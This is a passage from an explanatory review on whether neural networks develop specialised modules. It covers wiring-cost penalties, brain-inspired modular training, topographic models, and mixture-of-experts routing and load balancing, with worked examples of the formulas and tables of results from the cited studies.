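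Tomoda and colleagues suggest that functional specialisation probably drives the change in wiring. That would reverse the order in Helm-Burger's proposal, where wiring comes first. But their penalty acts directly on activity and doesn't reward denser connections within a group, so it's not surprising that activity changed first. The penalty on large weights seems to have linked activity to wiring. Without that penalty, activity in the signal task separated about as well, but the structural modularity score dropped from 0.088 to 0.013.

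The method has the same weakness as narrow links when tasks overlap. The two memory settings were independent, and so were the two chaotic signals. In the example of the thrown ball, both groups would need information about the speed, so a penalty on shared information would interfere with the task. The penalty also applies equally to both groups, so it doesn't determine which group does which job.

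### What a fly's wiring diagram adds

The evidence that wiring matters is stronger in the fruit fly. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, trained a network based on a measured wiring diagram to do a visual task, then used it to predict what different cell types respond to. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, used the wiring alone to predict that six cell types belong to a circuit for seeing shapes and respond to the orientation of whatever is in their part of the visual field. Later experiments would have to test these predictions.

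We can infer so much about function from a fly's wiring because the parts are not interchangeable. By contrast, two identical modules with the same inputs and outputs can swap jobs, however narrow the link between them. With ten such modules and ten jobs, the jobs can be assigned one per module in about 3.6 million equally good ways.

In the fly, each cell type has its own pattern of connections to other types. A cell that receives signals from two neighbouring points in view, one of them delayed, is well placed to detect motion between them, whereas a cell that receives a signal from only one point is not. Training can still adjust the strength of the signals, but the wiring already rules out most of the possible ways to divide tasks among the cell types.

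Béna and Goodman's networks had a little of this asymmetry when each module received its own digit, and they specialised more than when both modules received both digits. Helm-Burger's proposal might therefore benefit more from copying which brain areas connect to which than from making the links as narrow as possible.

The fly's wiring diagram has two advantages over a copy of the human cortex. Evolution shaped the fly's wiring for the kind of visual work the researchers were trying to predict, while an artificial network with human-like wiring might learn tasks that no brain performs. The diagram also records connections between individual cells, which the MRI maps behind Helm-Burger's proposal can't show.

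## Do wiring costs make modules grow?

A designer who puts a narrow link between two modules has to decide in advance what the modules are. With a wiring cost, the designer only gives every unit a position and penalises long connections, leaving the modules to be determined by training. Units that need to exchange many values should then end up close together, with few connections to the rest of the network.

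### What the penalty does to a connection

A network with a wiring cost trains to reduce

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{i,j} d_{ij}\,|w_{ij}|$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the error on the task, $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the connection between units $i$ and $j$, $d_{ij}$ is its length, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Take two connections with a weight of 0.5, one of length 1 and the other of length 10. If $\lambda$ is 0.001, the short one adds 0.0005 to the loss and the long one adds 0.005.

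Training keeps a connection only if weakening it slightly would raise the task error by at least as much as it lowers the wiring penalty. The long connection therefore has to be ten times as useful as the short one to be kept. Connections that fail this test shrink to zero. The more common penalty on squared weights rarely shrinks them to zero, because its pull weakens as a weight gets smaller.

The penalty can also produce a narrow link that nobody designed. Suppose five neighbouring units must all receive the same value from a unit at distance 10, and every connection has a weight of 1. Five direct connections give a penalty of 50 before multiplying by $\lambda$. One long connection to a relay unit beside the five, plus five connections of length 1, gives only 15.

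But the penalty applies to a connection's strength, not to how much information it can carry. If a signal crosses a connection of length 10 and then one of length 1, both with a weight of 1, the penalty is 11. With weights of 0.316 and 3.16, the signal arrives just as strong, but the penalty is 6.3. A long, weak connection still passes on a value, so distant units can exchange more information than one would guess from the wiring diagram.

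### Networks that evolved to save wire

The idea that saving wire might make a nervous system modular goes back at least to the neuroscientist Santiago Ramón y Cajal in 1899. Robert Jacobs and Michael Jordan published an early simulation in 1992. Their paper, *Computational Consequences of a Bias toward Short Connections*, starts from evidence that newborns' brains may be less modular than adults', in which case some modules must arise during development. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, report that Jacobs and Jordan's networks did become more modular when training also kept connections short. Later work with other learning algorithms failed to reproduce the result, which raised doubts about how general it was.

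Clune and colleagues evolved their networks in simulation instead of training them. They used the eight-pixel task on which Kashtan and Alon's networks had formed modules only when the goal kept changing, but they kept the goal fixed. Each network had to detect whether both the left and the right half of the picture contained certain patterns. It had at most 14 units between its inputs and its output, and its weights were whole numbers from −2 to 2.

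The program ran 50 trials of 25,000 generations, with 1,000 networks in each generation. In one version, only accuracy determined which networks left copies. In the other, wiring cost also affected selection, but only a quarter of the time, so accuracy remained more important. To calculate the cost, the program moved each unit to the position that needed the least wire, then added up the squared lengths of all connections. The cost did not depend on the connections' weights, so a network could not lower it by making long connections weak.

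| | Accuracy only | Accuracy and wiring cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Trials in which the left and right inputs fell into separate groups | 0% | 56% |
| Trials with one unit that solved the left half perfectly and another that solved the right | 0% | 39% |
| Median accuracy | 98% | 100% |
| Median generations to adapt when "both halves" became "either half" | 65 | 3 |

The last row comes from extra trials that began with networks that had already solved the first task perfectly.

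Selecting for low wiring cost also improved accuracy, perhaps because networks with fewer connections have fewer weights to get right, as Clune and colleagues suggest. They also searched for accurate networks at every combination of wiring cost and modularity, and found perfectly accurate ones throughout the range. Selection for accuracy alone therefore does not push networks out of the large region of non-modular solutions with high wiring cost. The perfect networks with the lowest wiring cost were all highly modular.

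Two controls make the result more convincing. Mutations that removed connections ten times as often as they added them did not produce modules, so the effect required selection for low cost. Shuffling the positions of the inputs, so that those from the same half were no longer grouped together, still gave a Q of 0.35. A cost that counted connections and ignored their length also produced modules, so distance was not essential in this task.

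Clune and colleagues also got modules from changing goals alone. When the goals changed at the best rate, the networks were about as modular as those evolved with a wiring cost, and combining the two produced more modularity than either alone. In *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy* (2016), Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues found that a wiring cost also led to modules made of smaller modules. Without a wiring cost, networks did not become hierarchical even when the task was.

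Networks with a wiring cost had a higher Q than networks without one even on a task that needed information from all eight pixels at once, and so had no separable halves, though their Q was not as high as on the separable task. Some structural modularity comes from reducing wiring alone. A high Q in a network with a wiring cost is therefore weak evidence that its groups do different jobs, and the table's rows on separate halves are more informative than its row on Q.

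### Brain-inspired modular training

*Seeing Is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023) introduced brain-inspired modular training, which adds a wiring cost to ordinary training. The method places each unit on a flat surface. Each layer is a row with its units spread evenly from 0 to $A$, and neighbouring rows are $y_*$ apart. The length of a connection is the sideways distance between its ends plus $y_*$. Training reduces the sum of the task error, the wiring cost and a similar small penalty on the constants that units add to their sums. If $A$ is zero, all connections have the same length, and the wiring cost becomes the standard L1 penalty, which only encourages sparsity.

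Finally, every 200 training steps, the program swaps the positions of some units to reduce the wiring cost. It ranks the units in each layer by the total strength of their connections, then swaps each of the top-ranked units with whichever unit in the same layer would lower the cost most, if any would. Both units keep all their connections, so the network's output doesn't change.

Ordinary training can't easily make such a move. Suppose a useful unit at position 0.2 has a connection of weight 1 from an input at 1.8 and another to an output at 1.8, with rows 0.5 apart. Each connection is 2.1 long (1.6 along the row plus 0.5 between rows), so the total is 4.2. An idle unit at position 1.8 could do the same work with a total length of 1. To transfer the work gradually, training would have to weaken the old pair of connections while strengthening a new pair. Halfway through, all four would have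 a weight of 0.5. If the units simply pass on what they receive, each route carries 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the signal, so only half of it arrives and the task error rises. Training would therefore tend to leave the unit where it is, whereas a swap moves it in one step.

Liu and colleagues compared three versions of each network, and averaged the results over five random starts:

| Task | Q, ordinary training | Q, L1 penalty | Q, distance and swaps | Performance, ordinary → distance and swaps |
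|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent formulas | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.58 | error 0.0052 → 0.0074 |
| Clock addition | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.54 | accuracy 100% → 100% |
| Fitting a line, small transformer | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.16 | error 0.00008 → 0.00018 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.24 | accuracy 98.5% → 98.2% |

On the first two tasks, the L1 penalty, which encourages sparsity, accounts for more than two thirds of the rise in Q. On the other two, distance and swaps account for nearly all of the rise. The loss in performance was small for classification but sometimes large in relative terms for numerical tasks. On another formula, which required the distance between two points, the error was about 11 times as high as with ordinary training, though still low.

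The independent formulas give the cleanest modules. The network receives four numbers and must compute $x_2^2 + \sin(\pi x_4)$ and $(x_1 + x_3)^3$. After training, it consisted of two parallel parts, one for each formula. The parts shared no important connections, so disabling either one should spoil its own formula's answer and barely affect the other's, which is a double dissociation. But the formulas have no inputs in common, so this is about the easiest task to divide.

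Clock addition shows that a visible module need not have a separate job. The network adds two numbers as if on a clock with 59 hours, so 50 + 20 gives 11. Its wiring split into three groups, each of which represented the numbers in its own geometric pattern. When Liu and colleagues disabled the groups one at a time, accuracy dropped from 100% to 15%, 29% and 34%. They compare the groups to voters in a majority vote, though a majority of three reliable voters would survive the loss of one, and this network needed all three. Because the groups share a single task, disabling them can show that they matter, but not that they specialise in different tasks.

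On the same task, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.000001 to the starting weights changed the later wiring considerably but left the modules mostly in the same positions. Completely different starting weights produced a variety of arrangements, usually with an odd number of modules. This suggests that studying one trained network would show what kind of structure to expect in another with different starting weights, but not where each part would be.

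### Units with similar functions become neighbours

A network that learns many tasks is a better test of specialisation. In *Growing Brains*, Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023) applied the same method to a recurrent network of 400 units on a square grid. The network learned 20 short tasks modelled on experiments with rodents and monkeys. The tasks fall into families whose members share steps, so one group of units can in principle serve several tasks.

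Liu, Khona and colleagues recorded how much each unit's activity varied during each task, and put units with similar profiles into the same functional group. They then tested whether members of a group were close together on the grid by measuring the average extent of the groups and the share of isolated units, meaning units with no member of their own group among their eight neighbours. For comparison, they shuffled the positions of the important units 10,000 times.

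In the network with distance penalties and swaps, both measures were far below the range of the shuffled versions. Networks with an L1 penalty or no penalty looked no different from shuffled ones. About 100 of the 400 units performed nearly all the computation, and most of these were in the middle of the grid. Connections generally became weaker with distance, but their strength had a second, smaller peak at about 0.6 of the grid's width, probably because of links between groups. So the network developed both dense neighbourhoods and a few long connections, which at least resembles the cortex.

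Performance suffered little. With the same number of active units or the same total length of wire, the network on the square grid made fewer errors than one with only an L1 penalty. When the units were in a single row, the trade-off was about the same as with L1. These results also held on a harder set of 84 tasks, which matter because the original 20 need hardly any communication between recurrent units. The functional groups were neighbours on the harder tasks too.

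*Growing Brains* does not show that the wiring cost created the functional groups. Earlier networks trained on such tasks had formed groups of units with similar activity without a wiring cost, as the task view predicts. Adding the wiring cost gave each group a location. Liu, Khona and colleagues did not disable the groups to see which tasks the network then performed worse on, so the evidence for specialisation consists of recorded activity.

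The penalty doesn't determine which part of the grid each group occupies, either. In this network, distance affects the penalty only for connections between recurrent units, not for connections to inputs and outputs. Rotating the whole arrangement by a quarter turn or reflecting it therefore leaves the penalty unchanged, so every solution has eight equally good versions. A group for one task that is in the top left corner after one run could just as well be in any other corner after the next.

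### Communication and the shape of a real brain

Jascha Achterberg, Danyal Akarca and colleagues published a related method in 2023, which they call spatially embedded recurrent networks. Their networks had 100 units in a three-dimensional box and learned to remember a goal, then choose the option that led towards it. The penalty on each connection depends on its length and also on how well signals can already travel between the two units by any route. This second factor is called communicability:

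$$C = I + S + \frac{S^2}{2!} + \frac{S^3}{3!} + \cdots$$

$S$ is a table of connection strengths, rescaled so that strongly connected units don't dominate. $I$ covers the case where a signal stays where it is. The term $S^2$ counts routes of two connections, $S^3$ counts routes of three, and so on. The divisors give longer routes less weight. A route of two connections with strengths of 0.5 adds 0.5 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.125, while a route of three such connections adds 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 6, or about 0.02.

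A pure distance penalty is the same for any two links of equal length and weight. With communicability, the penalty on a link is larger if the two units have many indirect routes between them, and smaller if the link is one of the few ways to get a signal across. The penalty therefore applies to the chains of connections along which signals travel, which Q does not measure.

These networks became modular, and units with similar functions ended up close together. They also became small-world networks, in which most connections are local but any unit can reach any other in a few steps. Yet the units had mixed selectivity, so saving wire produced modules in the wiring but not single-purpose units. This result is compatible with the view that general learners mix their signals.

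Later work replaces the abstract box with the shape of a brain. *Cortically Embedded RNNs* (Sevenster, 2025) places units at the centres of real macaque and human cortical areas and measures distance along the folded surface of the cortex. Sensory signals have to travel across the cortex to the frontal eye fields, which control eye movements. This is closer to Helm-Burger's proposal than a square grid is, because the network has fixed entry and exit points, so the whole map can't rotate freely.

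*Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology* provides evidence that the actual arrangement of brain regions matters. The researchers trained networks on a cognitive task in a space with the brain's geometry, then used them to predict fMRI recordings not used in training. Only the spatially embedded networks succeeded, and only when brain regions were in their true positions. An arrangement that just made neighbouring units similar was not enough.

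In the brain-shaped networks, a stable pattern of connections appeared before the match with brain activity, whereas Tomoda and colleagues found that functional modules came first under their penalty on shared information. Geometry shaped the wiring early in training, and the network then lost part of that pattern as it learned the task. The order probably differs because a distance penalty acts directly on wiring, while the penalty on shared information acts on activity. Neither result shows whether wiring or function would come first in a network without a penalty.

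Nearly all these networks are small, and *Paying the price for reach* (2025) reports that the emergence of efficient wiring in recurrent networks depends on their size. A result from a network of 100 units may therefore not hold for one with a million.

### Maps in which neighbours respond alike

Topographic models, a related approach, have reached much larger networks by dropping the penalty on wiring. They arrange units on a sheet and reward neighbouring units for responding similarly. They are inspired by the visual cortex, where neurons that respond most strongly to similar line angles are close together, and larger patches respond to faces, bodies or scenes.

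In 2024 Eshed Margalit and colleagues presented a topographic version of ResNet-18, a standard vision network with about 12 million weights. Its training included a spatial loss, which is lower when units that are closer together on the sheet respond more similarly. The main task, which needed no labels, was to recognise when two altered pictures came from the same original. The network developed both the small-scale map of line angles and the larger patches for categories, which earlier theories had usually explained separately.

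Deb, Deb and Murty (2024), in *TopoNets*, use a simpler loss that looks only at the weights. They arrange a layer's units on a sheet, so that the weights from any one input form a picture, with one pixel per unit. The program blurs this picture by shrinking it to a third of its height and width and enlarging it again, and the loss rewards similarity between the original and the blurred version:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} - \tau\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{C_i \cdot C'_i}{\|C_i\|\,\|C'_i\|}$$

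$C_i$ is the picture for input $i$, $C'_i$ is the blurred version, $N$ is the number of inputs, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the reward. For example, if blurring a row of six weights replaces each group of three with its average, the row 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1 stays the same, so its similarity to the blurred version is 1. The row 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1 becomes 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, −1/3, −1/3, −1/3, so its similarity is only 1/3. Training therefore favours sheets on which neighbouring units have similar weights from each input, which makes them respond alike.

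The drop in accuracy depends on how strongly the designer enforces the map. Deb and colleagues report that, with maps in similar places, accuracy fell 3% below the ordinary ResNet-18's with their method and 6% with Margalit's. At their strongest setting, it fell by 25%, compared with 41% for an earlier model that used local sideways connections. They also trained ResNet-50, which has about twice as many weights as ResNet-18. With a mild version of the loss, its map was about as smooth as those of earlier topographic models. This network did roughly as well as an ordinary ResNet-18, so adding the map lowered accuracy about as much as switching to the smaller network would.

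The loss also works in language models. Deb and colleagues trained two models with about 125 million weights, applying the loss to the first part of the feedforward block in each layer. On BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers the grammatical sentence in a pair, one model matched its counterpart trained without the loss and the other came close. Units that respond to words a similar distance back in the text clustered together. TopoLM, which Neil Rathi and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies a spatial loss like Margalit's to a language model about the size of the smallest GPT-2.

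A map can be smooth without containing modules. In a row of 180 units, for example, the first might respond most to lines 1 degree from horizontal, the second to lines at 2 degrees, and so on. Neighbouring units would respond almost identically, so the map would be very smooth, but it would have no borders. Disabling units 80 to 100 would impair the perception of nearly vertical lines and every task that uses them. The smoothness score in *TopoNets* is the difference between the highest and lowest correlation among pairs of units at different distances, so a gradual change can score as well as a set of sharply separate patches.

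The vision models do have patches. In one of them, the maps for faces and bodies largely coincided, with a similarity of 0.79, while those for faces and scenes tended to be opposite, at −0.41. This matches the layout of the human brain, but these similarities measure selectivity, not the effect of an ablation. The paper describes one experiment as lesioning, but that experiment removed the smallest weights throughout the network. Topographic models tolerated this better than ordinary ones, which shows that they have many dispensable weights but doesn't show whether any patch has a particular job.

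Deb and colleagues shrank the sheets in a language model until the affected layers had lost 80% of their weights, which reduced the whole model from 125.6 million weights to 102.3 million. Strongly topographic models kept most of their performance, presumably because neighbouring units were near copies of each other. The activity of topographic networks also varied in fewer independent directions. Deb and colleagues measured this by adding up the variances in all directions, squaring the total and dividing it by the sum of the squared variances. For example, four directions with equal variance score 4, while variances of 9, 1, 1 and 1 score about 1.7.

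Using fewer directions can make a network easier to compress, but may also make it less flexible. In the work on mixed selectivity, the number of dimensions determined how many yes-or-no rules a readout could learn. A network with a smooth map might therefore lose some of the flexibility that people who doubt modularity consider essential, without separating its functions. The drop in accuracy fits this explanation but doesn't establish it.

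The gap in size between the methods is large:

| Method | What the designer penalises or rewards | Largest network tested |
|---|---|---|
| Clune and colleagues | length or number of connections | 26 units, including inputs and outputs |
| Liu, Gan and Tegmark | length × strength, with swaps | small digit classifiers and a two-layer transformer 32 values wide |
| Liu, Khona and colleagues | length × strength, with swaps | 400 recurrent units |
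| Achterberg and colleagues | length × strength × communicability | 100 recurrent units |
| Margalit and colleagues | similar responses in neighbours | ResNet-18, about 12 million weights |
| Deb and colleagues | similar weights in neighbours | language models with about 125 million weights |

Penalising wiring directly has produced the clearest modules, but only in tiny networks, and the methods that work at a larger scale reward smoothness, which is not the same as short wiring. Ablation could help test whether smoothness also makes units more specialised, without any new training. Researchers could disable the face patch of a topographic vision model and measure its accuracy on faces and scenes, then do the same with the scene patch. As a control, they would disable equally selective sets of units in an ordinary network, wherever those units are. If both networks showed equally strong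 double dissociations, the map would have made the specialised units easier to find but no more specialised.

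## Do modules that compete for inputs specialise?

A designer can also make modules compete for inputs, so that whichever module handles an input best learns the most from it. In 1991, Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan and Andrew Barto trained competing networks to identify the object in a small picture ("what") and report its position ("where"). An extra input indicated which task to do. Different networks learned the two tasks, and each task tended to go to the network whose structure suited it. A network needs hidden units to identify the object but not to work out its position.

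Jacobs, Jordan and Barto noted that a task can be divided in many ways, and that a designer who wants a particular division has to restrict what the modules can compute. The division was easy to find in their system because the networks differed in structure and the input included a label for the task, but most later systems have neither of these features.

### How a router and its experts learn together

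The best-known design of this kind is the mixture of experts, in which a learned router divides each input among several subnetworks. Its output is

$$y = \sum_i g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

Here $E_i(x)$ is expert $i$'s output for input $x$, and $g_i(x)$ is the share the router gives it. The shares add up to 1. In a large language model, the experts usually replace the block of ordinary units in a layer, and the router gives only a few of them a nonzero share for each token. The model can therefore have many weights but use only a small fraction of them for each token.

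The router and the experts train together on the same error. Suppose the right answer is 10, expert A answers 6, expert B answers 4, and each has a share of 0.5, so the output is 5. Let the error $L$ be half the squared difference between the output and the target $t$, and let $s_i$ be the score from which the router calculates expert $i$'s share. The error then changes at these rates:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial E_i} = g_i\,(y-t) \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i} = g_i\,(E_i-y)(y-t)$$

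For A, the second rate is 0.5 × 1 × (−5) = −2.5, so raising A's score reduces the error. For B it is +2.5, so training lowers B's score. If the shares become 0.7 and 0.3, A's correction under the first formula is more than twice as strong as B's. A then improves faster, which increases its share further.

The same process can produce specialists. If A starts out slightly better at dogs and B at cars, each pulls further ahead on its own pictures. But if A starts out slightly better at everything, A gets all the inputs and B stops learning. Baptiste Rossigneux and Karim Haroun describe this self-reinforcing collapse in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*. With $k$ modules of equal size, the collapse leaves only about $1/k$ of the layer's capacity in use.

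### Why even use is not specialisation

Designers usually prevent collapse by penalising uneven use. The penalty that William Fedus, Barret Zoph and Noam Shazeer used in their Switch Transformer (2021) is proportional to

$$N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

where $N$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens that the router sends to expert $i$, and $P_i$ is the average probability that it gives expert $i$ before choosing. With four experts and perfectly even use, the sum has four terms of 1/4 × 1/4, so the result is 4 × 1/4 = 1. If one expert takes everything, it is 4 × 1 × 1 = 4. Fractions of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, with matching probabilities, give 1.2. Training can't adjust $f_i$ smoothly, because a token either goes to an expert or doesn't, so it adjusts $P_i$ instead. It pushes down hardest on the experts that receive the most tokens.

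The penalty can be 1 whether or not the experts specialise. Suppose the tokens are split equally among law, poetry, biology and computer code. Sending each topic to its own expert gives a penalty of 1, but so does sending a random quarter of every topic to each of four experts, although the experts would then learn much the same things. Narrow links also fail to prevent this duplication when modules have spare capacity.

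The penalty can even discourage specialisation. If 70% of the tokens come from law and 10% from each of the other three topics, having one expert per topic gives a penalty of 4 × (0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 2.08. Training would then push the router to split the legal text between experts.

### Learned assignments and correct ones

To find out how well competing modules divide the work, researchers need tasks for which they already know the right division. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, generated data using 2 to 32 rules and trained about 20,000 networks on it. In their illustrative example, the input contains the numbers 1 and 2 and a label for a rule, and the answer is 3 if the rule is addition and 2 if it is multiplication. The rules in the experiments were different weighted sums, different ways of looking up items in a list, or different ways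 of updating a memory.

They compared four designs:

- one large network without modules
- modules that each calculate their own share from the whole input
- modules whose shares depend only on the label for the rule
- modules assigned correctly by hand, one to each rule

There were always as many modules as rules, and the rules were equally common. One of the collapse scores is $1 - R\,p_{\min}$, where $R$ is the number of rules and $p_{\min}$ is the share of work done by the least-used module. Another score starts from the mutual information between rule and module, divides it by its maximum, and subtracts the result from 1. It is 0 when every module has its own rule and 1 when knowing the rule gives no clue about the module. Four rules show why both scores are necessary:

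| How the modules divide four rules | Collapse | Missing specialisation |
|---|---|---|
| One module for each rule | 0 | 0 |
| All modules contribute equally to every rule | 0 | 1 |
| One module is idle and another handles two rules | 1 | 0.25 |
| One module handles everything | 1 | 1 |

A load-balancing penalty cannot detect the case in the second row. Mittal and colleagues included this case as a baseline by activating modules at random.

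The hand-assigned modules performed best in most comparisons and learned faster. Networks that learned their own assignments beat the single large network only by a small margin. They specialised better than the random baseline but much less than the hand-assigned modules, and both collapse and poor specialisation got worse as the number of rules grew. This hardly mattered with few rules, because a single network often did as well. A correct division helped a lot when there were many rules, but training was least likely to find it in those cases.

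Basing the shares on the rule label alone improved specialisation only marginally, even though the label contains everything needed for a perfect division. Mittal and colleagues also prove that, with enough capacity, the networks that learn their assignments can represent the hand-made assignment, so training failed to find a solution that the architecture allowed. They did not use a load-balancing penalty, which might have reduced the collapse, but the random baseline suggests that balance alone would not have produced the right division.

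*Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (2019) proposes a design closer to Helm-Burger's, because its modules compete for input and exchange little information. *Fast and Slow Learning of Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (2021) describes how this works. At each moment, every module calculates how relevant the input is to it, and the $k$ of $N$ modules with the highest relevance become active. The modules then communicate sparsely through a second attention mechanism, which selects what each one reads from the others.

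The argument for this design is that competition tends to produce independent modules if independent physical processes generated the data. Suppose the network watches a video of two balls that rarely collide. A module that tracks one ball needs information about the other only when they collide, so it is efficient to have one module per ball. Text is much harder to divide this way, since almost any fact can affect which word comes next. *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* also recommends keeping each module simple, so that none can handle a task made of several parts alone. The architecture limits capacity and communication, but the data must also contain separable processes for the modules to specialise in.

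### What experts in language models respond to

An expert in a language model could specialise in a topic, a part of grammar or a handful of words. In 2024, Mistral reported that the experts in its Mixtral model showed no obvious division by topic but some syntactic regularities.

*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) argues that experts perform narrow operations, many of which matter only in certain subject areas. In its examples, experts in early layers handle parts of words, middle ones syntax, deeper ones knowledge of particular subjects, and late ones formatting. One expert in layer 15 of the model ERNIE responds to "and", "or", "that", "to" and "for", which join parts of sentences. Some experts, mostly in the middle and later layers, correspond to a topic. If this order holds generally, an expert's layer could be used to guess what kind of operation it performs, but finding the expert for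 a particular operation would still require searching the layer.

How a model is trained may affect specialisation more than how its router assigns tokens to experts. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) describes a model with 559 million weights and 256 experts, one of which handles possessive pronouns in the first layer. To measure specialisation, the researchers took the 20 tokens most associated with each expert and calculated how similar they were. The tokens were more similar in models that sent each token to one expert at first and to four later than in models that started with two. This held for both kinds of router they tried, and they attribute the specialisation to the training recipe.

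An expert may receive similar tokens without the model needing it to process them, so researchers would have to ablate the expert to test whether it is needed. Narrow experts are also of limited use for finding planning or deception in a model, because such abilities would probably involve many experts.

It is also uncertain how far these findings apply to models that process pictures as well as text. According to *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (October 2026), it was still unclear whether experts in pretrained models specialise at all. The paper examines three such models, Qwen3-VL, Kimi-VL and Gemma 4, for divisions by subject, type of input and kind of object. It also introduces ExpertLens, which looks for subject specialists in the router's weights without running the model on any data.

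Designers can build a division by topic into pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from large amounts of text. The simplest way is to label every document with its subject and send each subject to its own experts. *EMO* (2026) argues that such labels are ambiguous, hard to obtain and shaped by human preconceptions, and uses the boundaries between documents instead. For each document, the router selects a subset of the experts, and every token in the document must use experts from that subset.

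This makes experts less likely to specialise in single words. In a standard model, one expert could handle "the" wherever it appears. In *EMO*, a biology paper and a contract may use different subsets of experts, and an expert outside a document's subset can't process "the" in that document. Training therefore favours experts that are useful for many tokens in one kind of document. The model also has shared experts, which could handle words that are common everywhere. The added structure comes from the routing rule and from the fact that the tokens in a document are usually about the same thing, which serves as a weak label that needs no annotation.

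### Competition inside an ordinary layer

Modules can also compete without a router. Rossigneux and Haroun divided a layer of 512 units in an image classifier into four modules. For each picture, the network calculates the total strength of activity in every module, keeps the strongest module and sets the others to zero. Training adds a routing term to the classification error:

$$L_{\text{route}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} H(q_i) - H(\bar q)$$

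$B$ is the number of pictures in a batch, $q_i$ contains the four modules' probabilities for picture $i$, and $\bar q$ is their average over the batch. $H$ is entropy, which is 0 when one module has probability 1 and about 1.39 when all four are equally likely. If four pictures go with certainty to four different modules, the term is 0 − 1.39 = −1.39, the lowest possible value. The term is 0 if all the pictures go with certainty to one module, or if every picture has an equal chance of going to each module.

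The routing term therefore rewards decisions that are confident and evenly spread across modules. Confidently sending pictures to modules at random would score just as well as grouping similar pictures. The term doesn't use the category labels, so only the classification error can favour putting similar pictures together.

On pictures from 100 categories, this network was 57.8% accurate, compared with 58.8% for an ordinary one. The mutual information between a picture's category and its strongest module was 0.649 out of a maximum of 1.39, compared with 0.036 in the ordinary network. Related categories, such as different dogs or vehicles, shared a module about three times as often as expected by chance. A penalty that only concentrated the weights within modules raised the mutual information to just 0.049.

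A learned router with a load-balancing penalty did almost as well when there were four modules. With 16, its accuracy fell to 51.0%, while the network without a router stayed at 56.8%.

The ablations are less impressive than the mutual information. Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each category to the module that most often responded most strongly to it. They then disabled each module and measured the loss of accuracy in percentage points, both on the module's own categories and on the rest:

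| Network and hidden layer | Own categories | Other categories | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing modules, second layer | 22.4 | 11.4 | 11.0 |
| Ordinary network, second layer | 32.2 | 21.6 | 10.6 |
| Competing modules, third layer | 27.3 | 9.2 | 18.2 |
| Ordinary network, third layer | 19.9 | 13.1 | 6.8 |

In the second layer, competition made the choice of module far more informative about the category but barely changed the difference under ablation. The third layer provides much better evidence of specialisation, though even that result needs repeating because these figures come from a single random starting point.

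In a control experiment, Rossigneux and Haroun used the same routing term but left all the modules active during training instead of silencing the unselected ones. The modules still developed preferences for certain categories, but they worked poorly when the researchers later ran them one at a time, because each had learned to rely on the others.

The groups of categories were partly repeatable. Of the pairs of categories that shared a module in a network with four modules, 28% also shared one in a separately trained network with eight, twice the 14% expected by chance. But the modules are interchangeable, so chance determines which one processes a given group, such as dogs.

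### Unequal experts and the cost of using them

If experts differ from the start, each might develop the same role in every run. Cook, Akarca and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Like Processing Pathways Form in Models With Heterogeneous Experts*, tested whether such differences are enough to produce this consistency. Their networks had three layers, each containing a recurrent network of 32 units, another of 16 units, and a route that passed the input on unchanged. A router in each layer divided the work among these three at every time step. The networks learned 82 short tasks modelled on psychology experiments.

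For each task, Cook and colleagues calculated how heavily the network relied on large experts:

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\sum_{j} w_{j,t}\,s_j^2$$

$T$ is the number of time steps, $w_{j,t}$ is expert $j$'s share at step $t$, and $s_j$ is its number of units, which is 0 for the free route. If one layer gives the large expert a share of 0.80 and the small one 0.18, it contributes 0.80 × 1,024 + 0.18 × 256, or about 865. Shares of 0.05 and 0.34 contribute about 138. The researchers trained 20 networks and compared the 82 values of $C$ between every pair of networks:

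| Training | Average correlation between runs |
|---|---|
| Unequal experts, no added pressure | 0.03 |
| Penalty on $C$ | 0.15 |
| Penalty on $C$, divided by the error on each task | 0.71 |
| The same, with random removal of little-used experts | 0.51 |

Unequal experts alone produced almost no agreement, and adding a plain penalty for using the larger ones produced little more. Dividing the penalty by the network's error on the task accounted for most of the increase. The penalty for using large experts is then ten times higher at an error of 0.1 than at an error of 1, so the network can use them freely while learning a hard task but has to use them less once it succeeds.

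Although separate runs agreed, the networks still needed their little-used experts. Blocking every expert with a share below 2.5% reduced accuracy from 98.2% to about 16%. Cook and colleagues therefore disabled little-used experts at random during training. An expert with no share was off 80% of the time, one with a share of 5% was off 40% of the time, and one with 10% or more was never off. This lowered accuracy with nothing blocked to about 86%, but blocking little-used experts then reduced it only to between 74% and 78%. Like Rossigneux and Haroun's control, this suggests that modules learn to work without the others only if the others are sometimes removed during training.

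The fully trained networks used larger experts for harder tasks. *Brain-Like Pathways Form in Models With Heterogeneous Experts* (2025), a shorter account of the work, based on five runs, reports that the correlation between $C$ and difficulty was 0.12 in the original networks and 0.62 with the scaled penalty. When Cook and colleagues disabled the largest expert in every layer, the original networks fell almost to chance on all tasks. The full model still did well on easy tasks but much worse on hard ones, though this is only a single dissociation.

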